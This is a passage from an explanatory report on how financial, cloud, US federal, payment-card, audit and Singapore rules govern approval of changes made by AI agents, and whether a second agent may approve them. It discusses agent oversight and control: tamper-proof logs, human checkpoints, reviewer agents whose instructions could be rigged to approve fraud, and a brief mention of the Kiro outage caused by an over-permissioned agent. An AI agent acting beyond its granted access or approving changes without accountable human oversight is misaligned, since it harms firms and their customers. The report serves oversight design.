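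These companies need procedures for new releases, modifications, emergency changes and configuration changes. They must document each change and, as their risk assessment requires, test it and assess its potential impact before implementing it. Unlike Article 17, these rules do not expressly require approval. On their wording alone, a cloud company could let an agent's change go live after automated tests, without anyone separately deciding to release it.

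Another provision requires companies to separate conflicting duties "where applicable". A company that decides this does not apply must write down why. Very small companies can use other measures, such as closer supervision by management or more logging. A hosting firm with two employees may have nobody independent to approve a change, but it can keep a log that its AI agent cannot edit and have one owner read it every evening.

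The emergency rule is also looser than the one for finance. If a company cannot follow its usual procedure, it must record the result of the change and why it departed from the procedure, but the regulation does not require anyone to approve the change afterwards.

Some of the regulation's other requirements would limit the damage an agent can do even if nobody approves its changes. Companies must separate live systems from development and testing, and store backups outside the network of the system being backed up. Companies may let a service provider connect only after an authorisation request and for a set time, so a vendor-run agent should not have a permanent connection to a cloud company's network.

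If a failed change makes a managed IT service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the provider must also report the outage to the authorities as a significant incident.

### US government systems

NIST's *Special Publication 800-53* is a catalogue of security controls. Private companies can adopt it voluntarily, but US federal agencies must apply it to their systems and often extend it to suppliers. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standard* (2023) binds employees, contractors and external service providers.

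Control CM-3, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, covers the path of a change from proposal to follow-up. An organisation:

- decides which types of change to control
- reviews each proposed change of those types and approves or rejects it, with explicit attention to its effects on security and privacy
- documents the decision and implements the approved changes
- keeps the records for a period it chooses, and monitors the process.

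The first step of CM-3 gives the organisation more freedom than the EU's financial rules do. An agency could exclude creating indexes on small tables from CM-3, but it would need a good reason to exclude deleting columns.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* quotes NIST's explanation of the CM-3 control, which mentions change advisory boards that review and approve proposed changes. The control itself does not specify a human approver or require the approver to be independent of the requester. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* includes CM-3 in the Class C and Class D baselines, two of the control sets the US government uses to authorise cloud services.

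The companion control, CM-5, requires organisations to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who can access a system to change it. Instructing an agent to ask first does not meet this requirement, because it does not enforce those limits. CM-5 also has an optional addition called dual authorisation, which requires two qualified individuals for a change to sensitive components. An agent cannot be one of the two. The standard baselines do not include this addition.

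### Payment card rules

Card networks and the banks that process card payments contractually require businesses that store, process or transmit card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* identifies version 4.0.1 as the current one.

*Requirement 6.5.1*, WithPCI's unofficial copy of the rule, requires each change to a live system to have a reason, a description, a record of its security impact and "documented change approval by authorized parties". The company must also test that the change does not harm security and have a way to return the system to a secure state. The rule applies to the payments firm's customer database if it holds card data or could affect the security of systems that do.

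The company decides who can approve changes. Requirement 6.5.1 does not rule out an approver who also requested the change, though according to WithPCI, the standard separately requires different roles for live and test systems. If a company relies on manual review of its own software, the reviewer must be someone other than the author, and management must approve the result before release. Companies can use automated code review instead, which allows for AI reviewers, but they still need the documented approval under 6.5.1.

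### Audits of financial reporting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the US to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and most larger ones also need an auditor's opinion on those controls. The act does not prescribe a procedure for approving software changes, but auditors commonly sample changes to accounting systems and look for evidence of testing and approval, because a wrong line of code in a ledger can misstate thousands of sales. They also check whether a developer could have released a change alone.

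AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires auditors testing a control to determine whether it works as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. If a junior engineer approved an agent's change to the rules for recording revenue without understanding those rules, recording the engineer's name and the date would not make the control effective.

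The standard also accepts automated controls. An auditor can sometimes rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control if the program has not changed and the company controls program changes well. That works for a fixed rule that blocks any release without a passing test. This approach suits an AI approver poorly, because the vendor may update the model several times a year and the model may answer the same request differently on different days. The company would probably have to test the AI approver repeatedly on known good and bad changes and keep the results for the auditor.

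### Singapore's guidance on agents

Most of these rules predate capable AI agents. In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance specifically about agents, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The guidance is non-binding, according to Conventus Law, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it, but it sets out what one government considers good practice.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), revised in May and June, recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's task. Users can add their own checkpoints. Under this guidance, dropping the column clearly needs human approval, but the index change could proceed without it.

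IMDA also advises that an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without overwhelming the reviewer with raw logs. For a complex plan, the reviewer should be able to edit the plan before the agent starts, and for a high-risk action the company can require a written justification. If the supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers a new type of action, the system should refuse the action by default.

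Companies should also audit whether human oversight still works. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures are useful as warnings, but deliberately planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would give better evidence.

Another recommendation is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This would not have prevented the Kiro outage, because the engineer's own permissions were too broad. IMDA separately advises giving agents only the access their task needs, which deals with that problem.

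#### A ticketing agent with three levels of freedom

One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos rated each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes and the user confirms; a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks |
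| 30% | Corrections to links between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix |
| 10% | Releases to live systems, security and permission changes | People do the work without the agent |

Dayos is stricter about live releases than many companies that use coding agents, and plans to reconsider as safeguards improve. A bank would need to be careful with the access requests in Dayos's first tier. If a request gives someone new rights in a live system, the person who wants the rights also confirms them. Dayos puts permission changes in the third tier, so its routine access requests are presumably narrower, but a bank copying the scheme would have to specify which access requests count as routine.

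IMDA also treats changes to the agent itself as needing control. A small edit to its instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may require a full one. An update to a reviewing agent can alter which changes it approves, even if the proposing agent stays the same.

### May one agent approve another agent's change?

Suppose the payments firm adds a second agent that accepts or rejects the database agent's requests. Its acceptance would satisfy some rules' approval requirements but not others, depending on their wording.

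| Rule | Force | Who must approve | Must the approver be human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience Act, Article 17 | Law | A function independent of those that request and implement | Not stated |
| NIS2 digital provider rules | Law | No approver named | Not stated |
| NIST CM-3 | Binding on US agencies and many suppliers, otherwise voluntary | The organisation, often through a board | Not stated, but optional dual authorisation needs two individuals |
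| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Contract | "Authorized parties" | Not stated, but manual code review needs an individual |
| US financial reporting audits | Law requires a company to assess its controls, without a fixed approval procedure | Whoever the company's own control names | Depends on the control |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | A person, at significant checkpoints | Yes |

The wording of Article 17 could allow an AI agent to approve changes. It refers to independent "functions", while Article 20 of the same regulation distinguishes natural persons from systems. The NIS2 rules similarly require "individuals" with audit skills for independent security reviews but have no such requirement for changes. Two readings are plausible. A lawyer could argue that the drafters specified people where they wanted people, or that in 2024 they assumed a human would approve changes and saw no reason to say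 so.

The purpose of separation of duties is a better guide. Separating duties makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives someone with no stake in the change a chance to find mistakes. It also establishes who is responsible for the decision.

A second agent could help catch mistakes because it isn't rewarded for faster searches, but both agents may miss the same ones.

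The risk of fraud depends on who controls the agents. If the support tools team writes the instructions for both, one engineer could tell the reviewing agent to approve every change, including a fraudulent one. Under Article 17, the reviewing agent would need to belong to a separate function, and nobody who requests or implements changes should be able to edit its instructions, choose its model or switch it off.

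The agent cannot be held accountable. If it accepts a change that deletes customer records, a supervisor cannot question it about its judgment or bar it from working in finance. So the firm needs a named person who decides what the agent may approve and is accountable for the results.

One strong argument for letting AI agents approve changes is that companies already let software release them. When a deployment tool installs code that has passed its tests, it applies a rule that a person approved in advance. An AI reviewer could similarly check that a change belongs to a class that an independent person has approved. The comparison weakens as the agent's discretion grows. A person knows what they are accepting when they approve "indexes on these six tables, at night, if the test build takes under ten minutes", but not when they approve "anything the reviewing agent considers safe".

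IMDA's guidance similarly recommends using agents to monitor other agents in addition to human oversight, while keeping human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. The AI Act is stricter for high-risk systems and requires that oversight be assigned to natural persons.

At the payments firm, a second agent could reasonably clear routine index builds if the function that approves changes controls the agent and a named manager sets its limits. The firm should record this as the manager's advance approval, with the agent's check as evidence, so that an inspector does not have to decide whether software can be an approver. It should also ask its supervisor before relying on this arrangement, because the wording of Article 17 does not make clear whether it is allowed. A person in the approving function should decide whether to drop the column, since they can ask the finance department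 about the tax report and explain the decision afterwards.
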